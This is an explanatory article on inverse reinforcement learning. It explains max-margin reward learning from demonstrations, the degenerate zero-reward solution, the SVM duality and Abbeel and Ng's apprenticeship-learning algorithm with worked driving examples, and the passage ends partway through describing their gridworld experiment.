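# Learning a reward from demonstrations by maximising the worst-case margin over other policies

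## What does it mean to learn a reward from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, someone drives a car or picks a route across a city, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain what they did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to use IRL to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it can succeed at a task.

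Any behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than the next-best behaviour by the largest margin, an approach researchers still build on. Highway driving illustrates the terms needed to state this precisely. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) taught a simulated car five styles of driving from two minutes of demonstration each.

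### Policies, returns and features

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on earlier history. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the learner's car travels at a constant 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than everything else on the road. The driver has five actions, three that steer into one of the lanes and two that take the car off the road to the left or right. Because the speed is fixed, the driver can sometimes avoid a crash only by leaving the road.

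A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A careful driver and a reckless one follow different policies in the same MDP. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the algorithm observes. Many papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which can be misleading because in two of Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles the driver hit other cars on purpose.

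A policy's return is its expected total score, with later rewards counting for less:

return of π = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the car passes through, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal for a reward function when no other policy has a higher return.

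Abbeel and Ng describe each state s by a list of k features, φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The highway example has fifteen features. Five record which lane the car is in, or which side of the road it has left, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where a distance of zero means a collision. The weights w determine how much each feature matters and whether it raises or lowers the reward. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features can be more or less restrictive, depending on the features chosen. With one feature for every pair of state and action, a weighted sum can represent any reward function.

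Putting the weighted sum into the formula for the return gives a very useful identity. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of both the sum and the expectation:

return of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature when the car follows π. In the identity, w represents what the driver wants and μ(π) represents the results of the driving, so we can estimate μ(π) without knowing w. Abbeel and Ng sampled the simulator ten times a second for two minutes and calculated the feature totals from those 1,200 samples.

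Abbeel and Ng's "nice" driver put avoiding collisions first, and preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road. The published feature expectations for the lanes sum to one, so they can be read as shares of time. The driver spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, 20 per cent in the middle, 13 per cent in the left and 7 per cent off the road to the right, and had no collisions. The weights behind the policy they selected for this style were −0.0767 for a collision, +0.0318 for the right lane, just under +0.008 for each of the other two lanes, −0.0035 for going off to the right and −0.0439 for going off to the left. Multiplying each weight by the matching feature expectation and adding the results gives a return of 0.0214 for both the demonstrator and the learned policy.

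A coin toss can combine two policies, π₁ and π₂, into a third. Before setting off, the driver tosses a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then follows π₁ for the whole trip on heads and π₂ on tails. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). If one policy has a collision score of 0 and the other 0.1167, a fair coin gives 0.058. The driver tosses only once because tossing again at every step would switch between the policies mid-trip and lead to situations that neither produces alone, and the weighted average would no longer hold.

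Each policy's feature expectations can be plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Every point on the line between two policies is a mixture of them, so the reachable points form a convex set, a solid shape without dents or holes. A weight vector w is a direction in this space, and the optimal policy is the one whose point lies farthest in that direction. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the same geometric description using long-run state frequencies instead of feature expectations. A mixture's return is the weighted average of its policies' returns, so no mixture beats its best policy, and a search for an optimal policy can ignore mixtures. Mixtures matter when the target is a particular point inside the shape. Abbeel and Ng note that with k features a mixture of k + 1 policies is always enough to reach such a point, which means sixteen policies in the highway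 example.

### Why not write the reward by hand, or copy the driver?

Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt confident writing down a reward function for "driving well". Their conversations with engineers suggested that people mostly adjust the numbers in a reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. One difficulty, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), is deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

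Small errors in such numbers can produce very bad policies. Van Roy describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. It then waits a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. Suppose the designer instead gives the intermediate state a small positive reward, say M/20, because it lies on the way to the goal. If the wait is long enough, the policy with the highest average reward under the designer's numbers stays in the intermediate state forever. Under the true reward, that policy receives −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

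A designer can also imitate the demonstrator without a reward. Behavioural cloning treats the demonstrations as states paired with correct actions, and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. It is simple and needs no simulator, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as the dominant way of imitating from recorded data alone. Its weakness is that the learned policy never copies the demonstrator perfectly, and its errors lead it into situations that the demonstrator never met.

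If the copy chooses a wrong action on a small fraction ε of the H steps in a trip, it makes about εH mistakes. Each can spoil the rest of the trip, up to H steps, so the total loss can be on the order of εH². Foster and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that this quadratic growth can occur in an MDP with only three states. But they also weaken the case against copying by showing that, for a deterministic demonstrator, the loss grows only linearly with H when the copy learns by maximising the log probability it gives to the demonstrator's action and uses the same parameters at every time step.

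Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, are harder to copy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic copy's error in use can be exponentially larger in H than its error on the demonstrator's data, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result also applies to IRL if the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't try any. Learning a reward therefore does not by itself prevent compounding error. Planning or practising with that reward in the environment helps because training then includes the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

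I think the better argument for learning a reward is that it carries over to new situations.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of learning to cross a city quickly from example routes. A policy that copies the demonstrator learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at junctions the demonstrator never visited. A learned reward might instead capture a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. Copying also fails on the highway, where traffic differs on every trip and replaying the demonstrator's path would cause crashes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of using demonstrations from a simulator to train a robot for the real world, where the dynamics differ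 and extra constraints may apply.

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is route planning in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations never determine a unique reward. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues give the example of setting every reward weight to zero. Every policy then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, and the zero reward "explains" any behaviour. A constant reward has the same problem, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes it as a degenerate answer that fits the data but cannot distinguish the demonstrators from anyone worse.

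Less trivial rewards cause the same problem. We can add γh(next state) − h(current state) to the reward at each step, where h is any function of the state. Over a whole trip, the discounted additions cancel in pairs and leave only −h(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and does not change their ranking. On the highway, the added term could be a bonus for entering the right lane and, ignoring discounting, an equal penalty for leaving it. Researchers call this reward shaping, and more demonstrations on the same road cannot show whether the demonstrator's reward includes it.

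Rawat and Rust point out that the equivalence may no longer hold when the environment changes. A shaped reward that scores states and actions depends on the old road, because it scores "steer right" by where that action used to lead. On ice, where the car may slide straight on, the additions no longer cancel, and the shaped reward can favour different driving from the original. The ambiguity therefore does the most harm in new situations, and handling those was the main reason for learning a reward.

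The feasible reward set is the set of reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli observe that methods which pick an arbitrary member of this set often fail to generalise in experiments. More varied evidence can shrink the set. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching the same agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. A single set of demonstrations on one highway covers only one environment, so it does not provide this guarantee.

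The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Apprenticeship learning uses demonstrations to find a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator under an unknown reward, and it can succeed without identifying that reward. The return of a policy π is w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations μ have the same return whatever the weights w are. Abbeel and Ng accordingly guarantee a policy that performs close to the demonstrator's level, but guarantee nothing about the weights.

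### Beating the closest rival

An informative reward has to distinguish the demonstrated policy from other policies. The natural measure of this is the preference margin, the demonstrated policy's return minus that of a competing policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes using a competing policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse than the demonstrators, and selects the reward with the largest gap between them. This excludes zero and constant rewards. But many rewards favour the demonstrators over a bad baseline, so the comparison leaves much of their behaviour unexplained.

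The table below uses Abbeel and Ng's figures to show how much. It applies the weights for the "nice" style to all five demonstrations, using the six features whose values they report.

| Driving style | Collisions | Right lane | Off road, right | Return under the "nice" weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.066 | 0.0214 |
| Right lane, swerving off the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.291 | 0.0215 |
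| Nasty, hitting as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.0101 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0032 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 0.060 | 0.291 | 0.706 | 0.0022 |

The nice driver scores well above the three colliding styles, and its average margin over all four rivals is about 0.012. But the driver who keeps to the right lane and swerves off the road scores as high as the nice driver. On these six features, the weights explain why the nice driver avoids collisions but not why it changes lanes rather than leaving the road. A heavier penalty for leaving the road would separate the two. The nine missing distance features might also separate them, so the table should be treated as only an illustration. The average hides this tie because it includes the wider margins over the reckless drivers, while the smallest margin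 reveals it.

The rule is therefore to judge each candidate reward by the demonstrator's smallest preference margin over any rival policy, and to choose the reward for which that smallest margin is largest. A demonstrator who beats the closest rival by some amount beats every other rival by at least as much. The rewards compared must have the same overall size, since doubling all the weights doubles every margin without changing the preferences they represent. The rivals also include policies that nobody has demonstrated, well beyond the five drivers in the table. Ng and Russell wrote the rule as an optimisation problem, and Abbeel and Ng built an algorithm that finds new rivals as it runs.

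## What is the worst-case margin, and why can maximising it give an empty answer?

Write J(π, r) for the return of a policy π under a reward r, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. The worst-case margin is the demonstrator's smallest preference margin over all the rivals allowed, and choosing the reward that makes it largest means solving

maximise over r { minimum over π of [ J(π_E, r) − J(π, r) ] }

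The inner minimisation holds r fixed and varies π. Since π appears only in the second term, the margin is smallest against the rival with the highest return under r. The outer maximisation finds the reward under which the demonstrator's return exceeds the best rival's by the most.

Recent papers often write the same problem with the signs reversed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) looks for the reward under which the demonstrator is least suboptimal. It subtracts in the other order, so the inner step maximises the rival's lead over the demonstrator and the outer step minimises it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) scores behaviour by costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Both papers add a term for the randomness of the rival policy, and without that term both reduce to the objective above.

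### Why the size of the reward needs a limit

Margins grow in proportion to the reward, so if the reward's size is not limited, any positive worst-case margin can be increased by scaling up the reward, and there is no maximum. If every non-zero reward has a negative worst-case margin, shrinking the reward brings the margin closer to zero, so the maximum is at the zero reward.

*Inverse Optimization* (2021) treats scale as the easier of two difficulties because a normalisation constraint usually resolves it. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a common constraint is to limit the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. The harder difficulty is the zero reward, which still satisfies this limit.

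### An example with two features

Suppose two features, speed and comfort, describe a trip, and the demonstrator's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.6). Rival A has (1, 0), very fast and very uncomfortable. Rival B has (0, 1), the reverse, and rival C has (0.2, 0.2), poor on both. The margin over a rival is w·(μ_E − μ(π)), where μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations, so the three margins are

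- over A: −0.4w₁ + 0.6w₂
- over B: 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂
- over C: 0.4w₁ + 0.4w₂

| Weights (speed, comfort) | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.400 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.560 | 0.040 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.566 | 0.141 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.560 | 0.040 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

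Equal weights, (1, 1)/√2, have the largest worst-case margin in the table, and no other weights can match them. Mixing A and B with a fair coin gives feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). The margin over this mixture is the average of the margins over A and B, so the smaller of those two cannot exceed it. The difference between the demonstrator's feature expectations and the mixture's is (0.1, 0.1), a vector of length 0.141. A weight vector of length at most 1 therefore has a margin of at most 0.141 over the mixture, and only the unit vector in the same direction, (1, 1)/√2, reaches that value. With these weights, the smaller of the margins over A and B is also 0.141.

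The same reasoning works for any set of rivals. Their convex hull is the set of all points that mixtures of them can reach, and

maximum over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of { minimum over π of w·(μ_E − μ(π)) } = distance from μ_E to the convex hull of the rivals

The left side can't be larger than the right, because every mixture puts an upper limit on the worst-case margin, as the coin toss did, and the nearest mixture gives the lowest limit. To see that the two sides are equal, let p be the nearest point of the hull and let w point from p to the demonstrator. No rival can lie on the demonstrator's side of the line through p at right angles to w. If one did, a small step from p towards it would stay inside the hull and end up closer to the demonstrator, so p would not be the nearest point. In the direction w, every rival is therefore behind the demonstrator by at least the distance from p to the demonstrator.

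Mathematicians call this pairing a duality. Searching over weights approaches the optimal value from below, and searching over mixtures approaches it from above, so anyone with a candidate for each can check how far both are from the optimum. With a single rival, the hull is one point, and the formula becomes the identity Ho and Ermon use, in which the largest difference in return over all weights of length at most 1 equals the ordinary distance between the two policies' feature expectations.

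The distance is a straight-line distance only because the limit on w is on its Euclidean length. If the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 1, the best choice is (0.5, 0.5) and the margin is 0.1. If each weight can be as large as 1, the best choice is (1, 1) and the margin is 0.2. All three limits give the same preferences but different margins, so margins from papers that use different limits are not comparable.

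### The likeness to a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two sets of labelled points with the line (or flat surface, in higher dimensions) that leaves the widest gap on either side. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000) explain in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* that finding the widest gap is equivalent to finding the closest points of the two sets' convex hulls. Abbeel and Ng point out that choosing reward weights is the same calculation, with the demonstrator labelled +1 and every rival policy labelled −1.

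In the example, the SVM's dividing line is speed + comfort = 1.1, which runs halfway between (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). Rivals A and B lie on the edge of the gap and fix its position, so they are the "support vectors" that give the SVM its name. C lies much farther from the line, and removing it would change neither the weights nor the margin.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* takes the likeness further and prefers the word "classifier" to "reward function" for the learned weights, since they separate the demonstrator from the policies found so far and need not match what anyone cares about. The example supports this reading. Without rival A, the best weights are (0.970, 0.243), four to one in favour of speed, although the driver's behaviour is unchanged. The weights depend on the rivals in the comparison as well as on the demonstrator, so reading them directly as the driver's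 priorities would be a mistake.

### When the demonstrator is among the rivals

We picked A, B and C by hand, but the objective at the start of this section allows any policy as a rival, including the demonstrator's own. The demonstrator's margin over itself is J(π_E, r) − J(π_E, r) = 0 for every reward, so the minimum is at most zero. It is zero when the demonstrator is optimal under r, meaning that no policy has a higher return, and negative otherwise.

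The best possible worst-case margin is then zero, and every reward in the feasible reward set attains it, as does the zero reward. The objective separates rewards that make the demonstrator optimal from rewards that don't, but it doesn't rank rewards within the feasible set, so a solver may return any of them.

If we add (0.6, 0.6) to the rivals A, B and C, all positive weights that give non-negative margins over A and B tie for the maximum, so the ratio of comfort to speed can be anything from 2/3 to 3/2. At one end of this range, where the weights are proportional to (0.6, 0.4), the demonstrator and the reckless rival A have equal returns. That reward has the same objective value as equal weights, under which the demonstrator clearly beats A.

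These tied weights form a wedge with its tip at zero. Similarly, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the general case, where the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal form a cone and fixing the size of the reward takes a slice through it. The paper requires the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward, so excluding zero does not guarantee an informative answer.

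Excluding only the demonstrator's own policy from the rivals doesn't help either. A driver could follow A on one trip in a hundred, chosen at random beforehand, and copy the demonstrator on the rest. The margin over this driver is a hundredth of the margin over A, and following A on only one trip in a million brings it even closer to zero. A useful comparison has to exclude such near-copies or allow a smaller margin over them than over policies that behave very differently.

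### A rival that is better at everything

We can now add a rival D to the example with A, B and C. D has feature expectations (0.7, 0.7), so it is faster and more comfortable than the demonstrator. The margin over D is −0.1w₁ − 0.1w₂, which is non-negative only if w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. The margins over A and B sum to 0.2(w₁ + w₂), so they can both be non-negative only if w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. Together, these conditions give w₂ = −w₁. The margin over A is then −w₁ and the margin over B is w₁, so both are non-negative only if w₁ = 0.

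With D present, the only weights that satisfy every constraint are (0, 0), so there is no sensible reward to choose. This is worse than the tie above, where the feasible set still contained sensible rewards and the problem was choosing one.

Geometrically, the demonstrator now lies inside the hull of its rivals. A driver who follows D half the time and A and B a quarter each has feature expectations of exactly (0.6, 0.6), so the distance to the hull is zero. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort all problems with finitely many states and actions by an equivalent test. Put in terms of the example:

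- If the demonstrator is outside the hull, as with A, B and C, infinitely many rewards make it optimal, and some make it strictly better than every rival.
- If it is on the edge, non-zero rewards can make it optimal, but at least one rival always ties. A demonstrator at (0.5, 0.5) would tie with both A and B.
- If it is inside, as it is once D joins, no non-zero reward makes it optimal, whatever algorithm does the searching.

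SVMs fail in the same way. Crisp and Burges show in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* that the weight vector lies along the shortest line between the two hulls, and that it is zero when the hulls intersect. The variant they study can often avoid this by capping how much any single point contributes to a mixture, which shrinks both hulls. Their condition for a non-zero answer implies that the cap doesn't help here, because the same cap applies to both sets. The demonstrator's set has only one point, so the cap must let that point count in full, and the rivals' hull stays at its original size.

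Requiring the weights to have length exactly 1 does produce an answer, but a strange one. The best worst-case margin is −0.131, and two weightings attain it, (0.919, 0.394) and the same values swapped, (0.394, 0.919). Under each weighting, both D and one of the extreme rivals beat the demonstrator.

If the demonstrator were optimal for some non-zero weighting of speed and comfort, D could not exist. It can exist if the demonstrator makes mistakes or values something that neither feature measures. It can also seem to exist when a few recorded trips give a poor estimate of μ_E. Real demonstrations can involve all of these, so an empty answer is a practical risk.

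### Ways to exclude the empty answer

Abbeel and Ng compare the demonstrator only with the policies their algorithm has found so far. The demonstrator's own policy isn't among these, so the margin can be positive until the algorithm finds a policy or mixture that performs much like the demonstrator.

Another fix is the loss-scaled margin, which requires the demonstrator to outscore other policies by a larger margin the more they differ from the demonstration. The zero reward fails this requirement because it gives every policy the same score, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the loss function in Maximum Margin Planning with avoiding degenerate rewards in this way. However, someone must choose how to measure the difference, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) notes that this choice directly affects the algorithm's performance.

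Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Ho and Ermon, give rival policies a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are. Under the zero reward, the strongest rival then chooses entirely at random and gets the largest possible bonus. The strongest rival's lead over the demonstrator is smaller under a reward that explains the demonstrator's choices, so the zero reward no longer maximises the worst-case margin unless the demonstrator also acts at random.

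A rule can also exclude the zero reward, but it may still allow constant rewards. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) therefore maximises the gap to a known inferior policy. It suggests using a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, which is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. In the paper's experiments, a few trajectories from the inferior policy were enough.

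None of these repairs can make the demonstrator optimal when a rival policy like D is available. They break ties, or choose a reward under which some other policy scores higher than the demonstrator.

### Ng and Russell's linear programme

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* compares single actions instead of whole policies. It applies when there are finitely many states and the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities are known. In each state, it compares the demonstrator's action with taking a different action once and then following the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator is never compared with itself, so the margin can be positive.

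Label the demonstrator's action in every state a₁. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P_a be the table of transition probabilities under action a, with row P_a(i) for state i. The demonstrator's expected return V from each state is the reward there plus γ times the expected return from the next state:

V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix. Taking action a once in state i, instead of a₁, changes only where the car goes next. The loss is γ(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i))V. Leaving out the constant factor γ, write this loss as F_ai·R, where

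F_ai = (P_a₁(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹

Ng and Russell proved that the demonstrator is optimal exactly when F_ai·R ≥ 0 for every state and every other action, so that no single departure pays. Among the rewards that pass, their programme finds the one that solves

maximise Σᵢ { minimum over a ≠ a₁ of F_ai·R } − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F_ai·R ≥ 0 for all i and all a ≠ a₁, and |R(i)| ≤ R_max for all i

The first term adds up, over all states, the gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. R_max fixes the scale of the rewards. We can turn the problem into a linear programme by replacing the minimum in each state with a new variable tᵢ and requiring tᵢ ≤ F_ai·R for each rival action. Standard software can solve this efficiently.

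Take a road with two lanes and two actions, "steer right" and "steer left", each of which puts the car in that lane at the next step. The driver always steers right. The gap works out as R(right) − R(left) in both states, whatever the discount factor, so the programme maximises

2[R(right) − R(left)] − λ(|R(right)| + |R(left)|)

With R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the answer is +1 for the right lane and −1 for the left. A constant reward creates no gap and still incurs the penalty, so it does worse than the zero reward. When λ is above 2, the zero reward is the best answer again. The switch is abrupt because the gap and the penalty both grow in proportion to R, so the total is highest either when the reward reaches the limit R_max or when it is zero. Ng and Russell's programme therefore avoids the empty answer only if the user keeps λ small enough.

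It also takes the worst case over actions but sums over states, so a reward can leave a tie in one state and make up for it with a wide gap in another. Komanduru and Honorio proposed a stricter programme that requires every gap in every state to be at least 1 and minimises the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. Apart from scale, this is the same as fixing that sum and maximising the smallest gap in any state.

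They compared the two programmes on thirty random problems with five states and five actions, and thirty with seven of each. Each programme received the same transition probabilities, estimated from samples, and succeeded if its reward made the demonstrator optimal under the true probabilities. Given enough samples, the stricter programme succeeded in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. A likely reason is that a tie under the estimated probabilities can easily become a loss under the true ones. The problems were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about performance on larger ones, but it illustrates the drawback of averaging over states.

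In Komanduru and Honorio's theory, a larger worst-case margin also means that fewer samples are enough to guarantee a correct result. Suppose some reward, with absolute values summing to 1, achieves a gap of at least β in every state and against every other action. If each entry of the estimated F_ai is within β/2 of its true value, the reward from their programme makes the demonstrator optimal under the true probabilities. The number of samples that guarantees this accuracy grows with 1/β², so halving β quadruples the data required. If no reward achieves a positive gap everywhere, no finite number of samples is enough.

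Ng and Russell's second algorithm replaces the list of state rewards with a weighted sum of features, so it can handle infinitely many states. Their third needs only recorded trips, not the demonstrator's full policy, and again compares whole policies. According to The Gradient, the algorithm starts with one randomly generated policy and chooses weights that favour the demonstrator over that policy. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of rivals and chooses the weights again.

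## How is the strongest competing policy found?

For a fixed reward, the strongest competing policy is the one with the highest return. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so any standard solver will work. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the states are few enough to list, value iteration or policy iteration can find it exactly. Otherwise, a method such as Q-learning can estimate it by trial and error.

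The outer maximisation needs the margin over every policy. In a finite MDP, it is enough to consider policies that pick one fixed action in each state, because mixtures of these can produce all other achievable feature expectations. But a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 4^16,384 such policies. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, like Ng and Russell's third algorithm, therefore builds up a short list of competing policies. In each round, it adds the policy with the highest expected return under the current reward.

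### The algorithm step by step

The inputs are the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E, a tolerance ε and a solver.

1. Pick any policy π⁽⁰⁾ and compute its feature expectations μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that give the largest worst-case margin t over the rivals found so far.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Run the solver on the reward w·φ(s) to get a new optimal policy, and compute its feature expectations.
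5. Add this policy to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the optimisation problem

maximise t over w and t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ⁽ʲ⁾ + t for every rival j, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

The limit on the length of w is quadratic, so this step needs a quadratic programming solver or SVM software, whereas Ng and Russell needed only a linear programme. Each new rival adds a constraint, so t cannot rise from one round to the next. t is also the distance from μ_E to the convex hull of the rivals found so far, by the duality in the last section.

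When the algorithm stops, every reward within the length limit has at least one policy on the list whose return is within ε of the demonstrator's, or higher. Which policy that is depends on the true reward, and nobody knows the true reward. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or a second quadratic programme can find the mixture of them whose feature expectations lie closest to μ_E. The mixture is at most ε away, so for any weights of length at most 1

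|w·μ(mixture) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(mixture) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

This guarantee limits the difference in both directions. The mixture can't be much worse than the demonstrator, but it can't be much better either.

### A run on the speed-and-comfort example

In the last section's example, the demonstrator has feature expectations (0.6, 0.6). The available policies include A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (0.2, 0.2) and D at (0.7, 0.7). The algorithm starts from C.

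With C as the only competing policy, the best weights point from C towards the demonstrator, which gives w = (0.707, 0.707) and a margin of 0.566. Under these weights, A and B each have a return of 0.707, the demonstrator 0.849 and D 0.990, so the solver finds D. In the second round, the line from C to D passes through the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's distance to the hull is zero, the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops.

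The final mixture follows D with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. Its speed is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its comfort is also 0.6, so it matches the demonstrator exactly on both. On average, it drives better than the demonstrator on four trips out of five and much worse on the other. Anyone who knows that speed and comfort are both desirable would drop C and follow D alone. The algorithm does not have this information, but multiplicative-weights methods can use it by allowing only non-negative weights.

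The final weights are not evidence of the driver's priorities. At a margin of zero, both (0, 0) and (0.707, −0.707) are solutions, and the second rewards speed and penalises comfort. The weights from the first round look more sensible, but D scores higher than the demonstrator under them.

### The projection variant

Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic programme. It replaces the list with a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture. Each round sets w = μ_E − μ̄, finds the best policy under w, and moves μ̄ towards that policy's feature expectations, stopping at the point on the line closest to μ_E. In the example, μ̄ starts at C and moves 80 per cent of the way to D, which again gives 0.8 D and 0.2 C.

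Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that this is the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard 1956 algorithm for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E. They also point out that an estimate of μ_E from a few trips may lie outside the region that policies can reach, and the best step may then go past the new policy. The step must then be limited to between 0 and 1, because otherwise the mixture would contain negative probabilities.

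Frank–Wolfe corrects early mistakes slowly. A poor starting policy keeps some probability in the mixture, and each later step shrinks it only a little. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take probability directly from the policy that most worsens the mixture. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², though the constant depends on the shape of the hull and can be large. In a 5×5 gridworld and a small driving simulator, with ten runs each, away steps brought the learner closer to the demonstrator in the same number of rounds. The advantage grew as the solver got more computation, so an inaccurate solver can hide the benefit of a better outer algorithm.

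### How many rounds and how many demonstrations?

A geometric argument gives the number of rounds. Let d be the distance from the current mixture to the demonstrator, and let w point from one to the other. If the learner could follow the demonstrator's policy, the solver's answer must score at least as high as the demonstrator under w. The new point is therefore level with the demonstrator in that direction, or beyond it. The least helpful new point is exactly level and a distance L off to one side. The line from the mixture to that point passes the demonstrator at a distance of

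d × L / √(L² + d²)

which is always less than d. With k features between 0 and 1, L is at most √k/(1−γ). Progress is quick at first and slows as d shrinks. Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

rounds. Zahavy and colleagues' analysis removes the logarithm for the projection version.

The demonstrations only have to estimate μ_E. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy is within ε of the demonstrator if the number of demonstrated trajectories m satisfies

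m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Neither formula contains the number of states, so a huge state space does not increase either bound, though it may require much more computation in the solver. Both bounds are very conservative. With fifteen features, as in the highway example, and ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula in the proof allows about 11,000 rounds, and 95 per cent confidence requires about 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng used 30 rounds and one demonstration per driving style.

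The theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the true reward differs slightly from such a sum in each state, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest difference.

### The gridworld and the driving simulator

In their first experiment, Abbeel and Ng used grids of 128 by 128 cells. They divided each grid into 64 square regions and gave each region its own feature. A region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a positive reward and otherwise carried none. The agent tried to move in one of four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moved at random instead. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy.

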